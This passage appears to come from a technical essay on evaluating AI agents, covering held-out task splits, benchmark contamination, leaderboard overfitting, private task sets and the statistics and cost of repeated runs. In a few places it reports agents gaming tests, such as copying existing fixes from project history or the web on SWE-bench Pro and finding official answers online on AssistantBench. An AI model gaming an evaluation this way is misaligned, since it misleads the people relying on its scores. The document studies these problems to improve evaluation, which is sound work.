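Six websites are also very few to divide. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) has 20 web applications in six groups. Applications in a group involve similar work, such as managing files, but differ in their interfaces, login procedures and stored data. An evaluator could hold out one application from each group to test agents on a different interface with a similar type of work. The benchmark fixes the version of every application, which keeps scores comparable over time but prevents it from testing whether agents still work after an application is redesigned.

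Holding out an entire second benchmark is risky because it can overlap with the first. *WebGym* (2026), which combines ten collections of web tasks, makes its own split by task and website instead, on the grounds that many benchmarks share websites and task patterns. *WebChoreArena* (2025), for example, has 117 new templates but runs on four of WebArena's websites. It would be a good holdout for testing a WebArena agent on new tasks, but a poor one for testing it on new websites.

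### Public and held-out scores

Several recent benchmarks publish some tasks and keep others private. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide 1,865 software tasks by repository, the collection of files that makes up one project. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other repositories and is meant to mirror the public set. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that belong to startups. Two models appear in the results for both the public and the commercial set:

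| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 9.1% | 33.6 points |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 41.8% | 15.7% | 26.1 points |

Deng and colleagues attribute the low commercial scores to the difficulty of company code. Familiarity with the public code could contribute too, though they chose public projects with licences that discourage companies from training on them. The scores don't show how much each factor contributed. Neither does the change in ranking, because Claude Sonnet 4 might have relied more on familiar code or might be worse at the kind of work startups do. A fair comparison also requires the same limits on turns and spending for both sets.

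Benchek and colleagues provide a useful case in which overfitting is very unlikely. Their accounting benchmark has 160 private tasks, set in ten fictional companies, and ten public tasks set in an eleventh. These are the percentages of grading criteria that each model met:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.8% | 48.0% | +13.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.9% | 56.4% | +11.5 |
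| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.3% | 51.5% | +10.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.1% | 40.8% | +10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.0% | 32.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.6% | 24.4% | +3.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.1% | 42.7% | +1.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38.0% | 37.0% | +1.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.4% | 52.6% | −0.2 |

Models score an average of 6.3 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, and the public tasks are easier by design. Benchek and colleagues had three models attempt a larger pool of tasks, then ranked the companies by how poorly the models did. The ten hardest became the private benchmark, and the next hardest became the public set. The gap presumably doesn't come from developers tuning their models on the public tasks, because accounting experts wrote those tasks for the benchmark and Benchek and colleagues released them alongside it.

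This selection can also affect models unequally. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three models used for the ranking, has the largest difference, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also used and its difference is below average. With only ten public tasks, much of the variation may be chance.

### Separating difficulty from overfitting

Evaluators can measure the difference in difficulty between the public and held-out tasks by running reference agents whose developers couldn't have seen the public tasks. They then subtract the reference agents' drop in score from public to held-out tasks from the new agent's drop. Suppose a reference agent scores 50% on the public tasks and 42% on the held-out ones, and a new agent scores 70% and 50%. The new agent's score drops by 20 points, of which 8 are probably due to difficulty and the other 12 are a sign of overfitting.

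The subtraction is accurate only if the difference in difficulty is the same for every agent. Estimating that difference from one agent is unsafe. In the accounting results, the estimate would have been about zero using Muse Spark and nearly 14 points using Claude Opus 4.8. Several reference agents of similar strength to the new one would give a better estimate.

Another remedy is to make the development and test sets equally difficult from the start. *SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks in two simulators, generated its development tasks in the same way as most of its test tasks, with ten per template in each set. All design and tuning used the development set. If an agent scored much worse on the matching test tasks, overfitting would be a good explanation. Only the test set has a further 200 longer tasks, which combine two or three simpler ones. A lower score on these could mean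 that they are harder, so an evaluator looking for overfitting should report them separately.

Matched sets from the same templates can't detect every kind of overfitting. If an evaluator wrote 100 more tasks from WebArena's templates, STeP would probably do about as well on them as on the originals, because its policies would still apply. The evaluator would find no gap between the scores and might wrongly conclude that the agent could handle the web in general.

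To test for broader overfitting, a developer can collect a pool of websites and randomly assign each one, with all its tasks, to the public or the held-out set. Neither set will then be harder on average, and shortcuts for a public website won't help on the held-out ones. The same method works for software repositories or fictional companies. SWE-bench Pro's held-out set comes close to this design, since it mirrors the public set but uses different repositories. Deng and colleagues reserved it for future checks and published no scores on it with the benchmark.

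Random assignment works well only with enough websites or repositories, no matter how many tasks each one has. On WebArena, STeP scored 59% on the Reddit copy and 24% on the content management site. If each set had contained just one of these sites, its scores on the two sets would have differed by 35 points, even though its developers knew both sites. Reference agents are therefore still useful for checking that matched sets are equally hard.

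## Keeping held-out tasks unseen

A held-out set protects a benchmark only while agents and their developers can't see it. Tasks can leak into a model's training data, into a scaffold's worked examples, or onto a website that an agent visits during a run. Even if nobody has read the tasks, each published score reveals a little about them, and a developer can use that information by repeatedly adjusting and resubmitting an agent.

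### Solutions in the training data

SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its tasks come from public software projects, which AI companies also use for training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had released in August 2024, and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company did so because many of the hardest tasks had faulty tests or descriptions and because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

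An audit examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests require details that the description never mentions. For example, one set of tests looks for a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests check for features missing from the description, and the remaining seven have other problems. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, but the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

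Tests that require a name missing from the task description lower the scores of honest agents. Contamination raises scores, and it can help a model pass these faulty tests, because a model that remembers the original fix knows the required name. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a setting around version 4.1.

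Later scores fit the same pattern. The top agent on Vals AI's table in September 2026 resolved 97.0% of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 of its failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed at least 67 of them. The agent may have remembered the original fixes. It is also possible that some of the faulty tasks are very hard rather than impossible, and that newer models are better at guessing what a project's programmers would have done.

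OpenAI tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three models about every task, over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the solution, so another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

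This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each one remembered or how many points this added to its score. The company's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is therefore plausible but unmeasured. An evaluator could estimate the effect by comparing a model's success on tasks it can recite with its success on equally hard tasks it can't recite.

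OpenAI recommended the public set of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. But on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, the company withdrew this recommendation too, because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while software engineers in a separate review counted 249. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass.

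One defence against contamination is a marker string, also called a canary string. The benchmark's developer puts the same unique, random text in every task file, and AI companies exclude any document containing it from their training data. If a model can recite the string, it has probably seen at least one of the files. Marker strings would have done little to protect SWE-bench, though, because the original fixes are in the projects' own code, which doesn't contain the string. OpenAI also recommends putting published tasks behind a password and paying experts to write new tasks privately. Privately written tasks give the best protection of these methods, but they are expensive.

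### Examples in the scaffold and answers online

The worked examples in a scaffold can expose test tasks to a model that never saw them in training. TAU-bench's official scaffold did this, and Kapoor and colleagues had to discard about $1,000 worth of runs.

They found the leak by inspecting logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to read the records of runs and flag those that match a written description. They ran it on 2,184 records from four benchmarks. People then checked samples of the flagged runs on three of the benchmarks and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were right. However, those samples covered flags for ignoring instructions and for checking answers, not for shortcuts, and nobody estimated how many cases the tool had missed.

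A cheaper precaution is to search the scaffold's files for text from the test tasks before paying for any runs. The search will miss reworded tasks, so it's still worth reading the logs of a small trial. If it finds a match, the evaluator should remove the matching example and check whether the scaffold's instructions were also tailored to that task.

Agents can also find answers during a run. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent located the official answer in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. These cases would have counted as ordinary successes in the final score. Such finds were more likely because the team used the benchmark's public tasks rather than the private ones behind its official leaderboard.

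Software benchmarks have the same weakness when the fix already exists. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found that agents working on SWE-bench Pro could get existing fixes from a project's saved history or from the internet. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that CAIS hid the history and blocked access to the site that hosts the projects, but that stronger models may find other ways to get the fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions.

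Looking up a known fix is sensible in ordinary work, but it spoils the test because a buyer's new bugs have no published fix. An evaluator can cut off internet access for most coding tasks, but not for tasks that are about using the web. For those, the best option is to block the pages known to contain answers, inspect the logs, and decide before the test how to score a run in which the agent finds an answer anyway. Publishing the score with and without those runs would show how much they affect it.

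### The best of many scores

Suppose 100 equally able agents each have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator scores them all on the same 200 tasks. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the top agent will score about 59%. The usual 95% confidence interval around that score runs from 52% to 66%, which excludes the agent's true rate of 50%.

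The expected top score depends on the number of agents and tasks:

| Equally able agents, true rate 50% | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 55% | 52% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 61% | 55% |

In these figures, every result is an independent coin toss. Real agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which narrows the spread of scores. If all 100 agents always solved the same 100 tasks and no others, the top score would be exactly 50%.

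The 100 agents could come from 100 different teams, or from one developer who tried 100 prompts and published the best result, so the winning score can be inflated without anyone cheating. Scoring the winner again on tasks that played no part in choosing it exposes the inflation, because its expected score on those tasks falls back to 50%. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, builds this into its rules by showing scores on one part of the test set during a contest and using another part for the final ranking.

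The inflation can be worse when a developer uses earlier scores to design the next submission, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. For example, someone who knows none of the answers to a test of 200 yes-or-no questions could submit 100 random lists of answers, then reverse every list that scored below 50%. Each list would then match the right answers about 53% of the time. A majority vote across the lists would score about 71% on this test and 50% on any new questions. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) states that, in general, the accuracy gained this way can grow roughly with √(i/N), where i is the number of scores seen so far and N is the number of test items.

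Agents write programs and fill in forms, so few developers could use this exact trick. But many leaderboards publish which tasks each agent solved, and developers can learn much more from that than from a total score.

### Releasing less information

Computer scientists have designed scoring methods that limit what developers can learn about held-out tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem with reusing held-out data in a simulation. It used 10,000 held-out records with random labels, so no method could be expected to predict better than 50% on new data. A simulated analyst looked for the attributes that best matched the labels, checked each one against the held-out records, and combined 500 of them. The resulting predictor scored over 63% on those same records.

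Their remedy, the reusable holdout, hides the exact held-out score from the analyst and compares it with the score on the training data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed allowance of such answers. In the same experiment, this prevented the overfitting.

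An agent benchmark could try the same method with its public tasks in place of the training data. It would work badly if the private tasks were harder, as they are in Benchek and colleagues' accounting benchmark, because the difference in difficulty would keep using up the allowance even when agents were honest. The method also needs a lot of data, and most agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks.

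In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simpler rule for contests. The leaderboard updates a team's score only when a new entry beats the team's previous best by a set step, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Suppose the step is 4 points and a team's score is 48%. If its next agent scores 51%, the leaderboard still shows 48%. If the one after that scores 53%, the leaderboard shows 52%. The team therefore can't learn from small changes in its score, most of which are due to chance.

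Blum and Hardt proved that, with k submissions and n test items, the error in the Ladder's best displayed score is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3). For 100 submissions and 200 tasks, this bound is 28 percentage points times a constant, which is too loose to be useful for a typical agent benchmark. The Ladder may still help in practice. When Blum and Hardt simulated a deliberate attack, the Ladder's scores had only a small bias, while scores under Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate. On entries from a real Kaggle contest, the two methods gave statistically indistinguishable rankings, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent.

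A team can get around the rule by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, so that extra accounts bring no advantage.

### Selective submission to Chatbot Arena

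The best-documented dispute over selective submission concerns chat models rather than agents. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site in the month before the company released Llama 4. Developers could test many versions this way and publish only the best score.

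Singh and colleagues tested how much this could help by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can pick the best of several scores benefits from such chance differences. LMArena's argument about the size of the benefit is stronger. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000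 votes, and points out that the gain shrinks as people cast new votes on the published model.

Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several private versions. The site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release.

A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks gets no new votes that could correct an inflated score, so its organisers have more reason to adopt the remedies that Singh and colleagues proposed for the Arena. They proposed publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. At a minimum, a leaderboard should state how many times each developer has submitted. Readers could then use a calculation like the one above to judge how much of a lead might be luck.

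### Do rankings survive reuse?

The main evidence that this matters less than the theory implies comes from image recognition, where researchers had tuned their models on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested old and new models on them.

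Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one. Recht and colleagues conclude that this was because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because of overfitting. The rankings hardly changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new set and the fourth came first, while the weakest two of the 65 or so models stayed at the bottom. Overfitting should also have hurt the newest models most, because their developers could draw on the most earlier results, but the newest and most accurate models generally lost less. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

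Results from Kaggle's contests support the same conclusion. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that rankings on the public part of the test data closely predicted rankings on the private part. Its authors were "deeply surprised" by the findings on ImageNet.

Agent benchmarks may resist overfitting less well than ImageNet has. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so random variation in scores is about 16 times smaller than on a benchmark of 200 tasks. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that ImageNet's many possible labels also make its scores harder to exploit. That protection may well carry over to agents, since their tasks have even more possible answers. But it works only against someone who learns from scores alone, and the developers of STeP could read WebArena's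 tasks and write procedures for them.

The image models also learned from a fixed set of training images, so those studies don't address the risk that a language model will accidentally absorb test answers from the web. The evidence on ordinary tuning has a gap too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison on the test set.

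Rankings are most likely to hold on new tasks when all the competitors have had similar opportunities to overfit. A leaderboard that runs every model in the same plain scaffold comes fairly close to this, apart from differences in training data. A leaderboard that ranks custom scaffolds doesn't, because only some developers write procedures for the benchmark's tasks. The direct test would be to create new tasks by an agent benchmark's original procedure and run the old agents on them, as Recht and colleagues did with image classifiers.

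### Private, tiered and dated tasks

None of the common remedies blocks every route:

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Privately written tasks | Training data, scaffold examples and answers online | Costly, and testing a hosted model sends the tasks to its maker |
| Tiers with different levels of access | The loss of every task at once | Each tier has fewer tasks |
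| New tasks after a model's training cutoff | Training data | Difficulty can change, and the tasks soon become old |
| Fewer submissions or less detailed scores | Repeated scoring | Developers can use several accounts |
| Marker strings | Accidental training on the benchmark's files | Companies must filter for them, and copies may omit them |

The ARC-AGI-2 puzzle benchmark has public tasks for development, a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and a fully private set for contest entries. The semi-private set exists because an evaluator can test a commercial model only by sending the tasks to the company's servers, where only the company's promise stops it from keeping them. Contest entries run on machines without internet access, so the fully private tasks never leave the organisers' control, but nobody can test a commercial model on them unless its maker hands over the model.

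Dating the tasks helps evaluators detect contamination as well as prevent it. If a model does much better on tasks published before its training cutoff than on those published after, it may have seen the older ones. However, the newer tasks could also be harder. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, models scored over ten points lower on it, even though the researchers had carefully copied the original procedure. An evaluator who replaces a set of tasks should therefore run some reference agents on both versions. New tasks may also repeat old ones. Singh and colleagues found that many of the questions people asked on Chatbot Arena in one month were exact or near copies of questions from earlier months.

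For a small agent benchmark, the most practical approach is probably to compute official scores on a private set of tasks, strictly limit submissions, and reserve unused tasks for rescoring the top-ranked agent.

### Who may see a private set?

When tasks are kept secret, outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is an example of the risk. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce 300 of the problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout of 50.

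Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this arrangement. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a representative of Epoch AI said that the organization's contract had limited what it could disclose, and that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The reply also said that OpenAI employees had described the benchmark as "strongly held out", even though the company had most of the answers. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of its o1 and o3 models.

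The economist Paul Romer criticised the holdout in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, saying that Epoch AI would withhold only the solutions to the 50 problems and that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. This is a weakness because a company with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them or train a model on similar ones. Fifty problems are also too few for a sensitive check. If a model's true success rate were 50% on both the 250 shared problems and the 50 withheld ones, chance alone could easily separate the two scores by up to 15 points, so a smaller advantage from having seen the answers would probably go unnoticed.

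None of this proves that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders can't check. Publishing a written agreement alongside the first scores would have taken little effort.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find faulty tasks. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public. Anyone could inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026. A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an AI-assisted audit of 100 of these tasks. It reported tests that barely checked the required feature and one set of tests that a correct solution would fail. Because the tasks were public, an outsider could find these faults more than four months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

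An organiser can get much of this benefit by publishing a small random sample of tasks and no longer using them for scoring. If 42% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, the chance that 12 randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.58^12, or about 0.1%. The sample has to be random because organisers may be tempted to publish their clearest tasks. Someone also has to be able to recognise the errors, which is a serious obstacle for problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. For those, the organiser could pay independent experts to check a larger sample in confidence and publish the error rate they find.

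Each published score should come with a short record of who paid for the tasks, who has seen the questions, who has seen the answers, which companies have received the tasks through earlier tests, and what those companies have agreed in writing not to do with them.

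## Affording enough tasks and repeated runs

Simple baselines, reference agents, held-out sets and estimates of how much of a score is luck all require extra runs, and the cost grows quickly. At Yang and colleagues' limit of $4 a run, running one agent once on all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks could cost up to $9,176. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where almost every agent attempted each task only once. Ndzomga (2026) reports in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that one agent cost $2,829 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants, before any discount for cached text.

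Newer cost figures for full benchmarks are no lower. At June 2026 costs listed in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) for three frontier models, one pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935, and one over SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images, cost between $641 and $2,270. Small experiments are affordable. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, paid about $115 for 156 runs on command-line tasks, or 74 cents a run. But running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

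Grading can add to the cost of a run. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a set of 200 faulty web applications, a second agent checks each repaired application by operating it in a browser. Three such checkers were each correct at least 99% of the time on known cases, but their average cost ranged from $0.16 to $3.84 per task. Grading one pass over the benchmark would therefore cost $32 with the cheapest checker and $768 with the most expensive.

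### How wide the margin is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its developers could have written. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If an agent solves 60% of 200 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 7 points, so the agent's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

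The difference between an agent's public and held-out scores is subject to the error in both. Suppose an agent scores 70% on 300 public tasks and 58% on 100 held-out ones. The standard error of the 12-point fall is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or 5.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1 point to 23, so the fall is barely distinguishable from chance. Adding held-out tasks would narrow the interval, but the public score alone has a standard error of 2.6 points, so a fall of 5 points couldn't be distinguished from chance even with unlimited held-out tasks.

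The formula is too optimistic when tasks come in groups. An agent's results on WebArena tasks from the same template tend to be similar, so the benchmark's 812 tasks provide less information than 812 unrelated tasks would.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error. One is the choice of tasks, some of which are harder than others, and the other is the agent's randomness from run to run. Repeated runs reduce only the error from this randomness.

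Suppose an agent always solves 40% of tasks, never solves 20%, and has an even chance on the other 40%. Its average success rate is 60%, and the variance of a single result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Randomness between runs on the even-chance tasks accounts for 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 of this, and differences between tasks account for the other 0.14. With n tasks and k runs per task, the standard error of the average is √((0.14 + 0.10/k) / n).

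| Plan | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 200 | 6.8 points |
| 200 tasks, ten runs each | 2,000 | 5.4 points |
| 2,000 tasks, one run each | 2,000 | 2.1 points |

New tasks are clearly a better use of runs than repeats for estimating one agent's ability, but unlike repeats, they have to be written. Dong and colleagues note that the developers of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, reported spending twice as much effort per task on the evaluator as on the task itself.

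Real agents solve many tasks only some of the time. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of office tasks, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another.

The largest measurement of this randomness is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). They ran 12 configurations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts at tasks in total. The gap between a configuration's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. The invented agent above would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points on 500 tasks. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. On one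 task at that setting, two attempts by Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

The number of runs needed per agent, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d points when the standard deviation between runs is σ, is about

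15.7 × (σ / d)².

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. At $715 a run, comparing two agents would cost about $12,900 for the 2-point gain and $51,500 for the 1-point gain. The result would apply only to these 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out variation between tasks. The three models in the study were open models of moderate ability, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating the spread as a constant and advises evaluators to measure their own.

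### Comparing agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, neither can benefit from an easier set, and only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose agent A solves 60% of 200 tasks and agent B solves 66%. On two separate sets of 200, the 95% margin for the difference would be 9.4 points, so B's lead could be due to chance. On one shared set, B might solve 16 tasks that A fails, and A might solve 4 that B fails. The margin would then be 4.3 points, and the lead is probably real. If those counts were 36 and 24 instead, the lead would still be 6 points, but the margin would be 7.5.

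Wang calculates how much this helps for typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems:

| Comparison | Smallest difference that is significant at 5% |
|---|---|
| Different problems, one run | 11 points |
| Different problems, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Same problems, one run | 8 points |
| Same problems, averaged over many runs | 2–4 points |

Repeated runs help much more when comparing similar models on the same problems than when estimating a single score. Similar models tend to fail on the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem removes most of the variation between tasks and leaves mainly randomness between runs, which repeats average out. Repeats would help less when comparing two agents with very different strengths.

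Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same tasks is usually close to that of one model's score. If two models score around 60% on 500 tasks, a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

A paired test needs each agent's result on every task. Publishing these results for a private task set would give developers information to tune on, but the organiser can run the test and publish only the test's outcome.

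### Running only tasks of middling difficulty

A task that all agents solve, or that none solve, can't help rank them. Ndzomga therefore keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. On seven benchmarks, this filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. For the median agent, it would save about $95 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and $189 on Online Mind2Web.

Ndzomga tested the rule by choosing tasks from some agents' records and ranking other agents on them. When the other agents used a scaffold that wasn't in the records, the correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of the same size did equally well on average on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The rule's main advantage is that it avoids the risk of picking a bad subset at random. The worst random subset of Online Mind2Web had a correlation of only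 0.54.

These correlations come from agents that range from weak to strong, so they are weak evidence that the top few are ranked correctly. Absolute scores also became harder to predict under new scaffolds, so Ndzomga advises publishing only rankings from the reduced set. The rule fails on SciCode, a science benchmark, where only four of 65 tasks fall in the middle range. Applying it also requires full runs of at least five to ten agents first.

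The most serious problem arises when an agent is much stronger than earlier ones. It may solve nearly all the tasks that used to be moderately difficult, and the test no longer includes the hard ones that could separate it from its rivals. Leaving out hard tasks also makes agents look cheaper. On SWE-bench, Srinivasan and Menzies found that runs on the hardest tasks cost an average of $4.38, against $2.59 for moderately difficult ones, and that selecting tasks by difficulty understated the cost of a full run by 20%. They recommend estimating cost from a separate random sample of tasks.

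### Stopping runs early

EarlyEval shortens individual runs instead. In one run that Shi and colleagues describe, the agent made its only change to the code at step 23 of 45 and spent the remaining steps checking. They trained two small classifiers on records of finished runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The inputs include counts of edits and errors, the text of recent actions and, where available, the reference solution. After each step, the evaluator stops the run if either classifier is confident enough, and records that classifier's prediction as the result.

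With a 95% confidence threshold on SWE-bench Verified, the predictor stopped 35% of runs early, and its predictions for those runs were right 95% of the time. This saved 26% of steps and 33% of input tokens, and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 points. The training data excluded each test agent's runs, but all 16 agents used the same scaffold.

On Terminal-Bench, a harder test, the method saved 25% of steps at a 90% threshold when the agent's model was new to the classifiers, but only 7% when its scaffold was new. Predictions of success were often wrong there, so Shi and colleagues ranked agents using only the failure classifier. Wrong predictions can then only lower scores, and one agent lost 4.6 points. An agent that recovers from positions where earlier agents gave up would lose the most points, and that ability may be what makes a new kind of agent good. Shi and colleagues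 recommend the method for routine tests during development and full runs for any published score.

### Deciding from partial results

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two agents is better might stop once the answer is clear. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmarks, revealing the results a few at a time. The stopping rule allowed a winner to be declared only if the evidence was strong and every group of tasks, such as those from one software project, was proportionally represented in the results so far. Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if at most 5% of verdicts were wrong in either direction and at most 25% of comparisons remained undecided.

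| Benchmark | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 15% |
| TAU-bench | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | More than 95% |

With a quarter of the tasks (125), the rule made few errors on SWE-bench Verified, but only because it left 94% of comparisons undecided. The requirement for proportional shares probably caused much of this indecision, because the agents in 54 of the 78 pairs were more than 10 points apart, a gap that 125 tasks would usually be enough to detect. On SWE-bench Lite, relaxing the requirement by one task per group lowered the required share of tasks to 75%.

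Running the cheapest tasks first is a poor way to save money. In a test of only four agents on TAU-bench, the cheapest quarter of tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never covered the customer-service fields in the right proportions. It also missed both cases in which one agent led another by more than 10 points.

These percentages may not hold for a new agent. If the agent is unusually good at one kind of task, evaluators may need to run more of the benchmark to tell whether that strength outweighs its weaknesses.

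A buyer with many candidates can use successive halving, which spends the same small amount on testing each agent, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this on 34 SWE-bench runs, with limits on the chosen agent's cost of use. Testing everything would have cost $5,400. After spending $354, or 6.6% of that, the method picked an affordable agent statistically tied with the best affordable one in 80% of cases.

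A tie is easy to achieve on 48 tasks, where 40% of all pairs were tied. With a quarter of the full budget, the method found the actual best agent 60% of the time and fell short by an average of 1.4 points. The simulation also assumed that the evaluator knew the cost of each run in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was cheapest on four of the seven benchmarks, down from cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven. An expensive new agent is at particular risk because its share of the budget may not cover even one task before the first cut.

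### When the tests' errors exceed the gaps

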